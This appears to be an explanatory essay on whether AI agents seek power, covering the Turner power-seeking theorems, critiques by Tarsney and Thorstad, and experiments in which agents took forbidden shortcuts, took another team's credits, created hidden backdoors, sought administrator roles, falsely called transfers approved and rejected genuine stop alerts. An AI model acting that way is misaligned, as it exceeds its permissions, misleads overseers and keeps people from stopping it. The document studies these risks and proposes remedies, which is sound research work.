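The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applied this idea to software that only gives advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking such a system for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the system itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the system into an agent that pursues that goal. This doesn't have to be explicit in the plan, which could just involve people consulting the system constantly and always following its advice.

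Some readers of the post objected that a tool does what someone asks and then stops, just as a route planner asked the way to one town doesn't plan a route to another. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" does not rule out a plan that turns the tool into an agent. He is right, but the argument assumes a system that searches widely for the best plan and can model itself as part of one. Present language models don't search systematically through all possible plans, though they may well recommend themselves for the job. If the storage firm asked one how to keep the bill at $40,000 all year, "let me check the archive every night and delete what you don't need" would be a natural answer.

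That advice would probably be sincere, and it might be correct. The owner still has to accept it, so Armstrong's argument also depends on the pressure on people. Another reader of the post asked what would stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent through small changes that each look sensible at the time. Judging by the figures on allow-rules, this seems hard to prevent.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

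*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses the idea of convergent goals mathematically. To illustrate the main idea, suppose the storage agent can either stop now, leaving the backups as they are, or continue and finish with the backups archived, compressed or deleted. Stopping allows one outcome, while continuing allows three.

If the agent's goal is set at random by drawing a value for each of the four outcomes in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four require continuing, so an agent that always picks the best outcome will continue for three quarters of such goals, even if it has no dislike of stopping.

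Turner and colleagues reached their result without assuming that goals are random. They take any goal and consider every way of shuffling its values among the outcomes. Four different values can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest value falls on stopping in 6 of them and on another outcome in 18, which is three quarters again. Their general theorem is weaker but covers many more situations. Under certain conditions, if one choice offers a copy of everything that another offers, and possibly more, at least as many shuffled goals favour the first choice as the second.

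They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Leaving out some technical adjustments,

power of a position = the average, over many goals, of the best value the agent can reach from it

If the values are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a position with one possible outcome has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of a single draw. A position with three possible outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Continuing therefore gives the agent more power than stopping.

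Being switched off usually leaves an agent with only one possible future, so the theorem implies that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man dies, the game ends in one fixed state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most goals would therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), showed that having more options can strengthen the tendency. In one of the original examples, it raised the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters.

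### From useful power to seeking power

The theorem counts possible goals, but as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good one. In the storage example, 6 of the 24 arrangements of values favour stopping, and a firm that wants an agent to stop when told will try to give it one of those six. The theorem suggests that a careless choice is more likely to go wrong in one direction, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained model has a bad goal.

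The original result also applies only to agents that always make the best possible choice in a simplified world with a finite number of states. Trained models rarely do that. The follow-up extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. But training doesn't choose those settings at random. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing and then from feedback on its behaviour, and both could make it much more likely to stop when asked than a randomly chosen system would be.

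Even the amount of power an agent has can be hard to determine. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because options can't always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether permission to delete 40 files gives an agent more power than permission to email every department depends on the task. Tarsney argues that the claim is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which the storage agent is far from having.

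In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He says he could use more money for almost anything but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several aims might likewise decline a permission that would help with one of them. Thorstad mainly opposes the claim that AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which needs much stronger evidence than a proof that power is useful.

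To show that models understand such limits, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew the right answer, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task. It would also take much less to break the fifth premise than to threaten humanity's survival. For example, an agent that took over an administrator's account to finish a routine job would exceed its limits without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

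### What agents do in experiments

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks in 1,680 runs. Each task had an official route and a shortcut that gave the agent more resources, access or time. For example, the agent could take cloud credits from another team without the finance department's approval, submit a job under an account with higher privileges than its own, or disable the controls that would shut down its machine. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of runs.

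The researchers varied the circumstances to find out why. The differences they report imply the following rates.

| Circumstances | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 0.5% |
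| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Agents hardly ever took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task, which counts against a general tendency to seek power. They took forbidden shortcuts mainly when there was no other way to finish. In 89 per cent of the cases that a closer review supported, the agent had tried the official route first. Four tasks, including the one with the higher-privilege account, together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

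Models behaved very differently when they were stuck. In one task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, noting that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of all cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Some agents also gave false reports, such as calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", although this doesn't prove they meant to deceive.

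A small follow-up suggests an easy remedy. The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the agent had an approved way to report that it was stuck, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well. The storage firm could therefore give its agent a simple way to report "I can't reach $40,000 without breaking a rule" and accept that report as a valid result.

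In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking more directly. They gave seven models control of a simulated computer system and a total of 2,800 maintenance tasks. An AI judge looked for actions such as creating a hidden way back into the system or gaining unnecessary privileges. People then checked the judge's findings and confirmed such actions in 40 tasks, or 1.4 per cent. Warning the models that they would be terminated for poor results didn't increase the overall rate, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

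Some of the 40 cases may not have been power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 5.6 per cent, partly because it started tasks that nobody had assigned yet and invented instructions for them. But Azarm and colleagues also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, so the rate could leave out the small, routine expansions of access that matter most for tool limits.

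Agents misbehaved more when tasks were difficult, at a rate of 8.7 per cent for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 per cent for those that took five or fewer. Some models also refused to stop. The testers sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the agent to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, partly because they arrived as ordinary user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and asked for a signed message instead. The models had some reason to be suspicious, since impostors do send such messages, but in those runs a person with a real emergency would have failed to stop the agent.

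Developers have since released successors to all the models in both studies, and the tasks were short compared with what agents now do. The low rates are encouraging but could change in either direction. Newer models may behave better, but the permitted route fails more often in longer and harder tasks.

### Two cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic has described two incidents in which its agents tried to get access they hadn't been given. One involved the agent that searched for other access keys after a login error. In the other, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to get a role with full administrative control over the firm's whole cloud account. The automated check in Claude Code blocked the attempt.

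Plain problem-solving explains both cases better than a drive for power does. The first agent needed a key to continue and looked for one. The second had to make billing information readable, and the administrator role would certainly have worked because an administrator can read everything. People who set up accounts in a hurry make the same choice. It also isn't clear that the agent would have held the role itself, because the request may have been for somebody else's access. Anthropic classes behaviour such as using a key the agent happened to find as overeagerness, not as an agent pursuing its own goal.

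Evidence of a drive might include an agent collecting keys that its task didn't require, keeping the administrator role after finishing, or hiding what it had done. Anthropic reports none of these in either case. Two short descriptions can't rule them out, especially since the second agent never got the role and so had no chance to give it back.

The distinction is also less sharp than it first appears, because Bostrom's argument requires only that power help with whatever an agent is trying to do, not that the agent want power for its own sake. An agent that looks for a key with more access because its own has failed is a small example. The more alarming predictions describe power-seeking that is persistent and large in scale, whereas these agents sought one extra permission for one task, and there is no sign that they were preparing for later ones.

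Why an agent seeks more access matters to the storage firm mainly because it affects the remedy. An agent that is only solving a problem will often accept a legitimate way to get what it needs, such as a request form. In Anthropic's autonomy study, requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12 per cent of the occasions on which Claude Code stopped of its own accord. If agents wanted power for its own sake, a request form would help much less, and the firm would have to rely on limits that software enforces. It should have those limits anyway, because a wrongly granted administrator role is dangerous whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

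Requests can also cause a slower problem, because permissions accumulate. Suppose the storage agent asks for one additional permission a week, always for a good reason, and the manager grants it. After a year it has 52 new permissions. A human approved every one, so the fourth premise is still true, but the agent may now be able to read contracts, email outsiders and delete archives, a combination that nobody would have granted on the first day. Refusing reasonable requests would only stop useful work, so the firm could instead let each permission expire with the task that required it, unless the manager decides to renew it.
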